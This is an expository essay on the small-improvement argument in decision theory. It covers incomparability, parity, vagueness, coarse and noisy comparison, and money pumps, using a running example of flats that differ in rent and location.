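Students who knew the average rated applicants almost as if there were only two grades, above and below it. An extra 100 points made little difference unless it took the applicant past 1,250. Students who knew the range responded to every step. Students who knew neither gave ratings that did not differ significantly, although they had no obvious substitute. A lack of response therefore does not prove substitution.

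A better test is to make the improvement larger while holding the suspected substitute fixed. An agent that compares average scores with a threshold of 0.5 ignores the 0.2 rise in A's price score, but it will prefer A to B once A's price score exceeds 9. An agent that judges by photos will never respond to the rent, so changing its threshold won't help. The test also requires changing the substitute while holding the target fixed. New photos should affect the agent that judges by photos but not the one that applies a threshold to price and location.

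The bird survey covers only half of this test. Adding 198,000 birds made little difference, which is evidence against any modest threshold on the number of birds. To show that people judged by a mental image instead of the number, researchers would also have to vary the image, for example by showing some people a distressing photograph while keeping the number the same.

Kahneman and Frederick also describe a way to detect substitution. Researchers ask one group to judge the target attribute and another to judge the suspected substitute, then check how closely the answers match. In a 1973 study, Kahneman and Tversky gave people a description of a fictional graduate student. One group ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them, and another ranked them by how much he resembled a typical student in each. The two rankings correlated at 0.97, although the likelihoods should also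 have depended on how many students each field had.

A close match doesn't prove that the judge made a mistake, because people often use one attribute in place of another on purpose. Hsee and colleagues give the example of cholesterol, a proxy attribute for health. A doctor who relies on it knows that a patient's cholesterol level isn't the same as their health. A proxy can also be harder to evaluate than the thing it stands for, as a cholesterol reading is for someone who doesn't know the normal range.

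An agent ignores improvements that leave the attribute it judges by unchanged, whether it uses that attribute as a deliberate proxy or has substituted it for the target without noticing. The two cases should differ when the attribute no longer indicates the target. Suppose the listing for A includes a note that the photos show a different flat in the same building. An agent that had chosen photos as a proxy for quality should stop using them for that listing. An agent that had confused attractive photos with a good flat might read the note and still rank A by its photos. Researchers should include the note without drawing attention to it, because a pointed warning might prompt even the confused agent to correct itself. The same test could help with a language model that ranks products by their star ratings, since researchers may not be able to tell from its choices alone whether it treats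 the ratings as evidence of quality or as quality itself.

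## What does the small-improvement argument prove?

Hsee's students overlooked the number of entries in a dictionary because they couldn't tell whether it was high. Decision theorists are more interested in people who understand both options, see that one has improved, and still don't prefer it to the other. According to the small-improvement argument, such cases show that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor equally good. Philosophers disagree about what that would mean, and some deny that the cases show it.

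### From a test to an argument

In 1954, the decision theorist Leonard Savage described the basic test, which adds a small bonus to one of two options that a person is hesitating between. The bonus should settle the choice if the person was indifferent, but it may not if they preferred the option without the bonus. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) notes that Savage wanted only to tell indifference from preference and did not argue that some options can't be compared.

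In 1974, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa described a woman who has no preference between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but she has no preference between her virtue and $1,500 either. If she were indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, she would prefer $1,500 to her virtue. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh quotes de Sousa as saying that treating her as indifferent would violate transitivity, and that he would rather call the alternatives incomparable.

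Joseph Raz turned the pattern into a general test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He counts two valuable options as incomparable if neither is better and some third option, real or possible, would be better than one of them without being better than the other. Andersson and Herlitz trace the current debate to this test in *Value Incommensurability* (2022). Ruth Chang gave the argument its name in 1997. Her best-known example, from 2002, compares a career as a lawyer with one as a philosopher. She says that if neither is better, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary need not make the legal career better than the philosophical one.

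Chang insists that every comparison in the argument be in the same respect. In *Hard Choices*, she compares apple pie with lemon sorbet for how good they taste to the eater right now. Whipped cream improves the pie in that respect. A dollar bill under the plate would make the offer better but not the taste, so it would prove nothing about how the desserts compare in taste.

### The argument in six steps

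For the flats, let "better" mean better for the user, taking price and location together.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other. (Premise)
2. A+, with its lower rent, is better than A. (Premise)
3. Even so, A+ is not better than B. (Premise)
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. (From 2 and transitivity, since whatever is better than one of two equally good options is better than the other)
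5. A and B are not equally good. (From 3 and 4)
6. A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally as good as B. (From 1 and 5)

The second premise is safe, because A+ is the same flat at a lower rent. The first and third rest on judgements about the case, and both seem true only if the improvement is the right size. If it is too small, a critic can say the user failed to notice it. Chang responds by enlarging the improvement, adding a second dollop of cream and some cinnamon to a pie until it definitely tastes better. But a large enough improvement would settle the choice, as making flat A rent-free presumably would.

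The fourth step relies on transitivity, which is easy to overlook. In 2016, Messerli and Reuter, who studied how people respond to hard comparisons, published a version of the argument that they said did not need transitivity. They supposed that the two options were equally good and then replaced one with the other in a premise. Raleigh replies that this is legitimate for two names of the same thing, but that equally good options are still different things. Assuming that one can replace the other in every comparison already assumes the transitivity that the fourth step needs.

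### Incomparable, with nothing more to say

Raz takes the sixth step to show that A and B are incomparable. This requires the further premise that better, worse and equally good are the only ways two options can compare.

One objection is that reason cannot guide a choice between incomparable options. Chang thinks it fairly uncontroversial that people can choose rationally between careers or places to live, and she doubts that they could if the alternatives were incomparable. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, presents Raz's reply that reason determines which options are eligible and the chooser's will selects among them. In the flats example, reason would rule out A once A+ was available, and the user could then pick A+ or B at will.

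Boot thinks such a choice is only partly justified, because the reasons for the chosen option don't outweigh the reasons for the other. But he argues that the same is true if the options are comparable in some fourth way. If he is right, the objection does little to help Chang's own view.

### A fourth way to compare

Chang accepts the six steps but thinks that A and B may be on a par. Options on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good. As Andersson and Herlitz explain, Chang thinks the difference between such options has a size but favors neither option.

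Chang's main evidence is the chaining argument. In the original version, Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad artist. A series of small improvements turns Talentlessi into an artist as creative as Michelangelo. Under Chang's Difference Principle, a small change in one respect can't make two very different items incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart therefore remains comparable with each artist in the series, including Michelangelo. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must compare in a fourth way.

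Boot discusses a version with salaries and working environments that carries over easily to the flats. A flat that scores 1 for price and 4 for location is comparable with B, which scores 4 and 8 and so is better on both. Raising the first flat's price score by 0.2 at a time turns it into A after 35 steps. If no single step can end comparability, A is comparable with B.

Boot objects that the kind of comparison changes along the way. The user has to weigh price against location only once the price score passes 4, because until then the improving flat has no advantage over B. Chang had already answered a similar objection by restricting her principle to comparisons that involve a trade-off from the start. The chain could begin, for example, with a flat slightly cheaper than B but in a much worse location. Boot replies that if the price advantage is trivial, the user can ignore it, and there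 is still no trade-off. If it isn't trivial, calling B better assumes that price and location can be traded off, which the argument was supposed to prove.

That last reply is too demanding of Chang. Someone can believe that A and B are incomparable and still agree that a slightly lower rent doesn't make up for a terrible location. Suppose that any weight on price from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, with the rest on location, and that one flat is better than another only if it scores higher at every reasonable weight. B is then better than the improving flat when that flat's price score is 6.6, but not when it is 6.8. At a weight of 0.6, the flat with 6.8 scores 5.68 overall and B scores 5.6, while at a weight of 0.4, B is still well ahead. An improvement of 0.2 has ended B's superiority without making the flats equal, so the Difference Principle is false on this model.

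The model has a weakness too, since it is hard to believe that a weight of 0.6 is reasonable but 0.601 is not. But if the limits are blurred, the chain starts to look like a sorites, the ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) compares Chang's argument with one about money: a person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. Each step seems harmless because "rich" has no sharp boundary. Elson suggests that the Difference Principle seems plausible for the same reason.

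Elson argues that if "comparable with Mozart" has blurred limits, the chaining argument is probably a sorites. If it has sharp limits, some small step does end comparability, contrary to the Difference Principle. Chang would then need a separate argument for the principle, and her conclusion would rest entirely on that argument. Elson adds that he has not refuted parity or shown for certain that the chaining argument is a sorites. The argument about money must have gone wrong because everyone agrees that a millionaire is rich, but not everyone agrees that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

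In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies that "comparable" can't be vague unless one of the relations that make up comparability is vague too. This seems true, but Elson can accept it. He describes artists on a blurred border between being worse than Mozart and being incomparable with him, and "worse than Mozart" is also vague for them. Chang's account of parity also needs a further explanation. Somewhere along the chain of flats, B changes from being better to being on a par, and Chang has to explain why a small step can cause that change when it can't cause incomparability.

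### Is it just vague which flat is better?

Many philosophers think that vagueness explains the hard cases without any incomparability or parity. John Broome defends this view in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book. He compares a reddish orange with colors that run from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but some colors in between are borderline. Broome argues that "better" is vague in the same way.

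He relies on supervaluationism, the theory that a vague statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. For the flats, each weight on price from 0.4 to 0.6 can be one way to make "better for the user" precise. The table shows what happens to the argument at four of these weights.

| Weight on price | A against B | A+ against B | Premise that fails |
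|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | B is better | B is better | 1 |
| 0.49 | B is better | A+ is better | 1 and 3 |
| 0.50 | Equally good | A+ is better | 3 |
| 0.60 | A is better | A+ is better | 1 and 3 |

At least one premise is false at every weight. The premises may all seem true because people hear "A is not better than B" as "A is not definitely better than B". On that reading the premises hold, but the conclusion is only that none of the three relations definitely holds, although one of them does hold at each weight. Someone who believes in incomparability can use the same range of weights, so the arithmetic doesn't show which view is right. The two views differ over whether A has to rank above B at every weight to count as better, or only to count as definitely better.

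Broome's original argument against incomparability used what he called the collapsing principle. *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (Gustafsson 2018) states that principle as follows: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Suppose some flats in the chain are definitely incomparable with B, and the lower boundary of this group is vague. A flat at that boundary is definitely not better than B, but it is unclear whether B is better than the flat. The principle then implies that B is better, so the case was never unclear. Broome concluded that incomparability would leave no room for vagueness, although "better" is plainly vague.

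Gustafsson's counterexample involves two prospective cavaliers who differ only in their hair. One is clearly not bald and the other is borderline bald. For superficial reasons, baldness makes someone a worse cavalier. The borderline man is definitely not better than the other, but whether he is worse seems as unclear as whether he is bald. The collapsing principle, however, implies that he is definitely worse.

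Elson gave a similar example about holidays. He prefers large countries to countries that are not large, but otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland and that China is definitely better than France, from which Elson infers that France both is and is not large. Gustafsson doubts the inference, since being borderline large might be enough to make France better than Ireland. But Broome found the example convincing and no longer claims that the principle holds in every case. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) proposed a weaker version to avoid such counterexamples, which implies only that x is at least as good as y. Broome sees no independent reason to accept it.

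Broome now relies more on the fact that borderline cases come in degrees. If the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 count equally, A beats B over 50% of the range and A+ beats B over about 56%. The lower rent brings the flat closer to being better than B, without making it definitely better. On the incomparabilist's account, A and A+ have the same status, since both are definitely not better than B. Broome admits that this is inconclusive, because a defender of incomparability could find another way to measure how close a flat comes. But his account fits the natural thought that A's landlord has achieved something by lowering the rent.

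Chang's main objection is that people can settle a borderline case by decree, but not a hard comparison. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, someone can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. Stipulating that investment banking is a better career than interior design leaves open whether it really is. Chang calls what remains unresolved "resolutional remainder" and holds that it belongs to the question itself, not to anyone's feelings about it.

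The contrast may have more to do with what is at stake. Nobody has much reason to care whether Statham counts as bald. If it were unclear whether a patient counted as dead, a stipulation would hardly reassure the transplant surgeon, even if the only problem were the word's vagueness. Chang could reply that such a case involves a hard moral question as well as a vague word. But then the test works only for someone who can already tell vagueness from a hard moral question.

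### A ranking that nobody can find

Perhaps there is a correct ranking that the user doesn't know. In 1989, the legal philosopher Donald Regan argued that a fully rational person would never accept all three premises together. According to Raleigh, Regan thought that such a person should instead admit they are uncertain how the options compare. In the table, this would mean that one weight is correct but the user can't tell which. The argument would then fail because at least one premise is false, although nobody can say whether it is the first, the third or both.

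Ignorance explains some hesitation. For example, a tenant may not know how tiring the journey from flat A will be in winter. Chang replies that ignorance can't explain every case, because people have authority over some comparisons. Someone who has just tasted the pie and the sorbet doesn't lack information about which tastes better to them. She makes the same point about a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, and can judge which would hurt more.

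This authority may not be precise enough, though. A person can know that the pie is delicious without knowing exactly how it compares with the sorbet. Epistemicism, a rival to supervaluationism, holds that every borderline statement is true or false but that nobody can find out which. Anyone who accepts epistemicism and agrees with Broome that hard cases are borderline can say that there is always an exact ranking and that tasting more pie won't reveal it.

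Chang also argues that people don't need to know how options compare, as long as they are certain enough to act. Someone on the way to work may be sure enough that the kitchen lights are off without going back to check. In the same way, a person might be sure enough that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. The ignorance account allows only the second judgment. A and B are equally good at exactly one weight, 0.5, so the user can be confident that they are not equally good, but should then be just as confident that one of them is better.

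The ignorance account implies that there is an exact weight that no amount of questioning could uncover. It is hard to see what in a user's tastes or circumstances would make 0.4931 correct and 0.4932 wrong. Epistemicists accept the same consequence for baldness, where they hold that an exact but unknowable number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else. Opponents who replace the exact weight with a range face a similar problem, since a range from exactly 0.4 to exactly 0.6 has two boundaries that are just as hard to justify.

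### The argument in reverse

Raleigh leaves aside what the conclusion means and asks why anyone should draw it. The six steps assume transitivity and reject completeness. He points out that someone could keep the same three premises, assume completeness and reject transitivity:

1. Neither A nor B is preferred to the other, A+ is preferred to A, and A+ is not preferred to B. (The original premises)
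2. If neither A nor B is preferred, the agent is indifferent between them. (Completeness)
3. The agent is therefore indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to A, but does not prefer A+ to B. (From 1 and 2)
4. Transitivity fails. (From 3)

If the premises are true, transitivity and completeness can't both hold, but the premises don't determine which one to give up. De Sousa faced the same choice when he called his example a case of incomparability.

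An agent can satisfy the premises of the small-improvement argument even if it assigns every flat an exact value on a single scale. Suppose it values A at 6, B at 6.3 and an improved A at 6.6, and prefers one flat to another only when the first is worth over 0.5 more. It then prefers the improved A to A but has no preference between either of them and B. Its preferences alone are therefore no evidence that the flats are incomparable.

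One could resist Raleigh's argument by defining indifference by Savage's test, so that an agent is indifferent only if any improvement would settle the choice. The threshold agent is then not indifferent between A and B, and its preferences are incomplete by definition. But this only changes the name of the requirement that the agent breaks, and doesn't show that the flats are incomparable either.

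Defenders of the original argument usually say that transitivity is far more secure than completeness. Raleigh weakly shares this intuition, and he quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. But philosophers have proposed many counterexamples to transitivity, including long series of tiny changes like Luce's cups of coffee. The usual defense of transitivity is the money-pump argument, but philosophers dispute whether it succeeds and whether it also counts against incomplete preferences.

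Raleigh reports that *The Case for Comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) argues on linguistic grounds that preferences are necessarily complete. The word "older" illustrates why language might matter here. If we learn that neither of two people is older, we conclude that they are the same age, without wondering whether their ages are incomparable. If "better" follows the same pattern, the sixth step can't be true, so at least one premise must be false, however plausible it seems.

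Age has a single dimension, while flats differ in price and location. This difference does not by itself make "better" incomplete, because comparatives with several dimensions can also be complete, as "better" would be if the user had an exact weight. A defender of completeness can treat the remaining hard cases as vague, as Broome does with colors. However, the linguistic evidence is disputed. According to Raleigh, Broome argued in 2004 that it supports transitivity but not completeness. How people use the word "better" may also be a poor guide to what they have reason to prefer.

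### From preferences to values

The argument is strongest when its premises describe what someone reliably chooses. An observer could see a tenant choose A+ over A every time but waver between B and each of them. Neither vagueness nor ignorance would make those observations false. They would show that the tenant's preferences violate either completeness or transitivity, but not that the tenant is being reasonable or that the flats themselves are incomparable.

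To draw a conclusion about the flats, we need a link between preference and value. Andersson and Herlitz describe one proposed by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which one option is better than another if and only if rationality requires people to prefer it, and two options are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. With this link, someone who thinks the tenant's pattern is rational, and who keeps transitivity, can conclude that none of the three usual relations holds between A and B. To conclude that A and B are incomparable, they would also need Raz's assumption that there is no fourth relation. To conclude that A and B are on a par, they would need the Difference Principle or some other reason to think that the two are comparable.

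## Can coarse categories or noisy comparison explain the puzzle?

A tenant may always take A+ over A but waver between B and each of them without believing that any flats are incomparable. Perhaps flats are better or worse only in broad categories, and a slightly lower rent doesn't move a flat into a better category. Or perhaps the tenant has an exact ranking but applies it unreliably, because weighing rent against location is hard.

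### Values that come in clumps

Hsieh (2005), in *Equality, Clumpiness and Incomparability*, proposed that some values are "clumpy", meaning they sort options into groups too broad for a small improvement to matter. Suppose the user wants a decent home, and a flat can only be unfit, decent or excellent as a home. A, A+ and B are all decent, so none is a better home than the others, although A+ costs less than A.

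The rounding agent produces the same ties by discarding a finer score. If the value itself comes only in coarse steps, no finer score exists, and measuring the flats more carefully would not break the tie.

Hsieh sees no reason to distinguish "on a par" from "equally good" when a value is clumpy. So if flats A+ and A are in the same clump, he is committed to saying that they are equally good, and therefore that A+ is not better than A. The second premise of the small-improvement argument, that A+ is better than A, would then be false.

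That is hard to accept for the flats. Hsieh could reply that A+ is better in price but not as a home, and Chang's rule that every comparison must be in the same respect would support him. But the user cares about price and location together, and in that respect a lower rent surely makes the same flat better. The proposal fits other values more easily. A flat either has a valid safety certificate or it doesn't, and slightly better wiring in a certified flat doesn't change its status.

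A user who accepts clumps could still take A+ over A by adding a second rule that, within a clump, they prefer any flat that dominates another. Neither A+ nor B dominates the other, so the user still has no preference between them. But the original puzzle remains, because the clumps explain why the user doesn't rank A+ above B as a home, but not why the lower rent decides between A+ and A and doesn't decide between A+ and B.

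Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, also argued that others can exploit an agent with clumpy values through a money pump. *Clumps and Pumps* disputes this. Hsieh did not think that clumps explain every hard case, and his 2005 article also defends the possibility of incomparability. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argued that people can justifiably choose between incomparable options, so such choices can be reasonable without a fourth relation.

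According to Hsieh, a fourth relation would also make "at least as good as" intransitive. If the phrase covers options on a par, it is true of A compared with B and of B compared with A+, but not of A compared with A+, because A+ is better. A defender of parity can avoid this by using the phrase only for "better or exactly as good". The relation then stays transitive, but it doesn't hold between A and B in either direction.

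### Broad categories and large improvements

Andreou (2022), in *Parity Without Imprecise Equality*, also links parity to clumps but denies that options in the same clump are equal. On her view, A+ can be better than A while both are on a par with B. She therefore keeps the premise that Hsieh has to give up.

Andreou's main challenge is that moderate and even large improvements can leave two options unranked. She points out that in de Sousa's example the offer for the woman's virtue rises from $1,000 to $1,500, which is not a small change. Many philosophers, however, treat parity as rough equality. On that reading, as Mozaffar Qizilbash explains in another chapter of the same book, a slight improvement may leave two options unranked, but any significant one should make the improved option better. In 2017, Boot also described options that remain unranked after a significant improvement, and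 concluded that they are incomparable. Andreou replies that they may still be on a par if even the finest categories that apply to them are very broad.

Suppose again that one flat is better only if it scores higher at every weight on price from 0.4 to 0.6. The landlord now cuts A's rent until the flat scores 9.9 for price, almost the maximum. At a weight of 0.4, B still scores higher, by 6.4 to 6.36, so A is still not better. A and B started four points apart on each attribute, so even a modest range of weights can leave them unranked after a large cut in rent. If two options remain unranked after a large improvement to one of them, that is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond an unsettled weight.

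In a talk on incomparability, Andreou extended the idea to huge improvements. If even a huge improvement to one option fails to make it better than another, the two can hardly be roughly equal, and incomparability looks more likely. But she thinks this conclusion can be avoided, because two options can be comparable in a coarse sense if both are positive, both are negative or both are fairly neutral. If there are incomparable options, at least one of them must fit none of these labels, perhaps because it combines something very good with something very bad. Andreou argues that even such an option would not prove incomparability.

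She concedes that this makes comparability a much weaker claim. Someone can still deny that any options are incomparable, but only because comparability requires so little. The user gains almost nothing from learning that A+ and B are both positive.

Categories are more useful for ruling options out. In *Choosing Well*, Andreou applies them to the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that causes pain and earns money each time he turns it up. Each step adds so little pain that he always prefers the next setting, yet he would rather be back at the start than at the last setting, where he is rich and in agony. Andreou proposes that he should not choose a setting from a category he ranks below another available one. He may be unable to say which of two neighboring settings is better overall, but he can tell that some settings are good and others terrible.

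The rule doesn't tell the self-torturer exactly where to stop, because no single step seems to take him from good to terrible. But it does forbid the clearly terrible settings, which may be enough. *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024) examines whether appraisals such as "good" and "terrible" can resolve Quinn's puzzle.

### An exact ranking, applied unreliably

In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) model a chooser who has an exact value for every option but finds some comparisons harder than others. The chooser receives a noisy signal about which of two options is better, and the signal is more reliable when the comparison involves less of a trade-off.

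For example, a customer who uses 10 GB of data a month would pay $45.50 on a phone plan that charges $11 plus $3.45 per GB, and $55.45 on one that charges $10.95 plus $4.45 per GB. These plans are easy to compare, because the first is 5 cents worse on the monthly fee and $10 better on data. A third plan, at $32 plus $1.60 per GB, would cost $48, so it is also cheaper than the $55.45 plan. This comparison is harder, because the customer has to weigh an extra $21.05 in fees against a saving of $28.50 on data.

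Shubatt and Yang measure the ease of comparing options x and y by a ratio:

ratio = |U(x) − U(y)| / Σ |β_k(x_k − y_k)|

U is an option's total value, x_k is its score on attribute k, and β_k is the weight on that attribute. The numerator is the difference in total value, and the denominator adds up the differences on every attribute, whichever option they favor. The ratio is 1 when one option dominates the other and 0 when the advantages cancel out exactly. It is 0.99 for the first phone comparison and 0.15 for the second.

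A curve then converts the ratio r into a chance of choosing the better option. With the settings Shubatt and Yang use in their simulations, that chance is 1 − 0.5√(1 − r). The table applies this formula to the flats, with a weight of 1 on each attribute. The last row shows a hypothetical, much larger rent cut, which raises A's price score to 9.6.

| Comparison | Difference in total value | Summed attribute differences | Ratio | Chance of choosing the better flat |
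|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 100% |
| A+ against B | 0.2 | 4.2 + 4 = 8.2 | 0.02 | 50.6% |
| A at 9.6 for price against B | 1.6 | 5.6 + 4 = 9.6 | 0.17 | 54.4% |

A+'s 0.2 advantage guarantees that the agent chooses it over A but barely affects the choice between A+ and B. Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice, so by his definition this agent prefers A+ to A and lacks a preference between A+ and B. Yet the agent ranks all the flats by a single number, so its underlying preferences are complete and transitive. The pattern behind the small-improvement argument can therefore arise even when an agent's underlying preferences are complete.

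The model differs sharply from a threshold rule when options differ on only one attribute. A threshold agent ignores a one-cent rent cut, but an agent in this model always chooses A+ over A even if the rent is only one cent lower, because there is nothing to trade off. Shubatt and Yang allow for a fixed rate of slips, which would make the choice of A+ somewhat less than certain, but the rate doesn't depend on the size of the improvement. They acknowledge that dominance is harder to spot in some cases than in others and that their model doesn't account for this.

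An improvement can also never reduce an option's chance of being chosen over a given rival, which is not true of every model of noisy choice. In one by He and Natenzon, the denominator is the straight-line distance between the options. With equal weights, raising an option from (5, 5, 0) to (10, 5, 0) then makes the agent less likely to choose it over (0, 0, 0), because the distance grows by a larger proportion than the value.

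### Do people choose this way?

Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio with choices between phone plans that had two to four kinds of charge. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and some earned a bonus based on how much money they saved that customer. Each participant made 50 choices, including 10 repeats. The study covered 662 pairs of plans, with an average of 37 choices per pair.

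When one plan nearly dominated the other, participants changed their answer on about 5% of repeats. They did so more than four times as often for the pairs with the lowest ratios, and they were also slower and less confident on these pairs. Controlling for the amount of money at stake did not change these results, so similar costs alone do not explain why the low-ratio pairs were hard.

The advantage of this design over questions about careers or desserts is that one plan was always cheaper for the customer, so people's wavering can't be due to incomparable options. The design shows that trade-offs alone can make people inconsistent, but it can't show that the same thing happens when someone hesitates between two careers.

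Random noise probably doesn't explain all the errors, even for phone plans. A straight line fitted to the results gives an error rate of about 32% for ratios near zero. If everyone had erred independently at that rate on every pair, they would have changed their answer on about 44% of repeats, by the formula 2e(1 − e) that Birnbaum and Gutierrez used. The corresponding line for repeats gives only 26%. Some participants may have remembered their first answer, but others may have consistently chosen the worse plan, for instance by ignoring one of the charges. An error rate of 32% is also well below 50%, so people may notice A+'s advantage over B more often than the simulation settings suggest.

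The results were similar in other kinds of choice. In data on nearly 10,000 pairs of lotteries, people changed their answer on 16% of repeats when the ratio was highest and almost 30% when it was lowest. For payments at different dates, the rate rose from about 5% to about 20%. Shubatt and Yang also compared the model with a benchmark that included a neural network. The model captured 70% of the variation the benchmark could predict for phone plans, and over 90% for lotteries and delayed payments.

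A further experiment suggests that hard comparisons distort prices as well as choices. When choosing directly, the 151 participants usually preferred a likely small prize, such as a 94% chance of $4.75, to an unlikely large one, such as a 19% chance of $23.50. On average, they valued the unlikely large prizes more highly when stating how much money each gamble was worth, but valued the likely small prizes more highly when stating what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble.

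Shubatt and Yang's explanation is that people who find an option hard to compare with the items on a list tend to place it near the middle. Suppose a researcher tries to measure how large an improvement a tenant needs by listing possible rents for A and asking at which of them the tenant would prefer A to B. The answer may depend more on which rents are listed than on the tenant's preferences.

### Telling the explanations apart

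The table below compares five agents that could each fail to prefer A+ to B. The larger improvement is again a rent cut that raises A's price score to 9.6 and its average to 6.8. The grading and threshold agents pick at random when they have no preference.

| Explanation | A+ against A | A+ against B | Much larger improvement, against B | Repeated choices between A+ and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded ties (whole numbers) | Tie | Tie | Prefers the improved flat | Even split |
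| Threshold of 0.5 | No preference | No preference | Prefers the improved flat | Even split |
| Omitted attribute (location alone) | Tie | Prefers B | Still prefers B | B every time |
| Noisy comparison | Chooses A+ | Leans very slightly to A+ | Leans slightly to the improved flat | A+ about 50.6% of the time |
| Incomparability (any weight from 0.4 to 0.6) | Prefers A+ | No preference | Still no preference | No particular rate |

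Only the last two agents reliably take A+ over A. A large improvement distinguishes the agent that ignores rent from those that use grades or a threshold. The agents that use grades give the same answers as those that use a threshold throughout the table, but their answers would differ for two flats just either side of a grade boundary.

Researchers should also swap the order of the options. An agent that breaks ties by choosing the first flat listed will choose the same flat every time if the order stays fixed, which looks like a firm preference.

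Noisy comparison and incomparability are much harder to separate. With the simulation settings, an observer would need about 27,000 choices between A+ and B before a rate of 50.6% was two standard errors above 50%. With the larger rent cut, the observer would need about 530, which is feasible with software but not with most people. But a rate above 50% would not rule out incomparability. If the flats are incomparable, the chooser may take either one but doesn't have to take each half the time, and a tenant who regards them as incomparable may pick the cheaper one more often.

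An agent with shifting tastes can also be hard to distinguish from a noisy one. If an agent draws a new weight on price between 0.4 and 0.6 for each choice, with every weight equally likely, it would take A+ over A every time and A+ over B 56% of the time. A noisy agent with a steeper curve could match both figures. After the larger rent cut, however, the agent with shifting weights would take the improved flat 92% of the time, and the noisy one about 81%. Researchers therefore need to test improvements of several sizes.

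In other cases, observing more choices won't show which explanation is right. An agent that rounds a finer value and an agent whose value is itself coarse can tie the same flats, and differ only in whether there was a finer value to round. Similarly, a tenant may choose A+ over A but waver between either one and B. Vagueness, parity, incomparability and an unknowable ranking are all compatible with that behaviour, because they differ only in what is true of the flats.

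Response times and confidence don't answer the question either, since a person may be slow and unsure because the arithmetic is hard or because there is no right answer. A better test is to do the arithmetic for them. Shubatt and Yang's model implies that a choice gets easier when someone combines several differences into fewer. If a tenant wavers only because the sum is difficult, showing totals of 12.2 for A+ and 12 for B should settle the choice. A tenant with no exact weights for price and location can reject the totals, because they count the two equally. In the phone experiment, the customer's data use determined the weights. A tenant has no such figure, unless the advantage of a better location is something measurable, such as a lower train fare.

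## Is it irrational to be unmoved by a small improvement?

Suppose the tenant rejects those totals, always takes A+ over A, and still has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. Decision theorists who consider such preferences irrational usually argue that someone could use a money pump to exploit the tenant. But the clearest money pumps work on agents whose preferences, unlike the tenant's, run in a circle.

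### Paying to end up where you started

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens in 1955 with someone who has the offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could instead offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate goes by rank when the salaries are $500 apart but by salary when they are $1,000 apart. As with Tversky's employer, ignoring small differences on one attribute produces a cycle. The candidate prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean charges $20 for each swap:

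1. The candidate swaps the full professorship for the assistant one, which pays $1,000 more.
2. The candidate swaps the assistant professorship for the associate one, which has a higher rank and pays only $500 less.
3. The candidate swaps the associate professorship for the full one, for the same reason.

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less. Since the candidate still prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, the dean can start again.

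A candidate who knows the whole series of swaps in advance can avoid the money pump. Suppose only the third swap costs money. The candidate can predict that an associate professor would pay to become a full one, so accepting the second swap would lead to the full professorship minus $20. The assistant professorship is better than that, so the candidate declines the second swap and pays nothing. Gustafsson accepts this reply. He thinks a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows all the offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more need not be irrational.

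His improved version puts the payment first:

1. The dean asks for $20 to go away and leave the candidate with the full professorship.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate professorship for free.
3. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers the assistant professorship for free.

At the third offer, the candidate would take the assistant professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and the candidate would take associate. So the first offer is a choice between paying $20 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor. A candidate who values the higher rank at more than $20 will pay, although refusing all three offers would have secured the same contract for free.

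Foresight doesn't help here, because it is what leads the candidate to pay. Earlier money pumps for agents with foresight required the agent to keep trusting its own rationality even after an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) aims to remove this weakness. In the dean's new scheme, a candidate who looks ahead makes a choice that ends the series at once, so it doesn't matter how they would reason after a mistake.

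### Swapping A+ for B and B for A

The tenant's preferences contain no cycle, so the dean's scheme won't work. But their preferential gap leaves them open to the two swaps described earlier, in which an agency offers B in exchange for A+, and then A in exchange for B. A tenant who accepts both ends up with the original flat at a higher rent.

The tenant can refuse either trade. A tenant who tossed a coin over each offer would accept both, and so lose out, only a quarter of the time. Gustafsson admits this makes the series a poor way to exploit anyone, since the agency might end up with A+ in place of B. He still thinks accepting both trades is irrational, because the tenant knowingly gives up something for nothing.

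Gustafsson then argues that the first trade was the mistake. The second wasn't, because by then A+ is no longer available and the tenant doesn't prefer B to A. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does afterwards, so the first trade was a mistake even if the tenant keeps B. A cautious tenant who knew that A was the next offer would never give up A+ for B.

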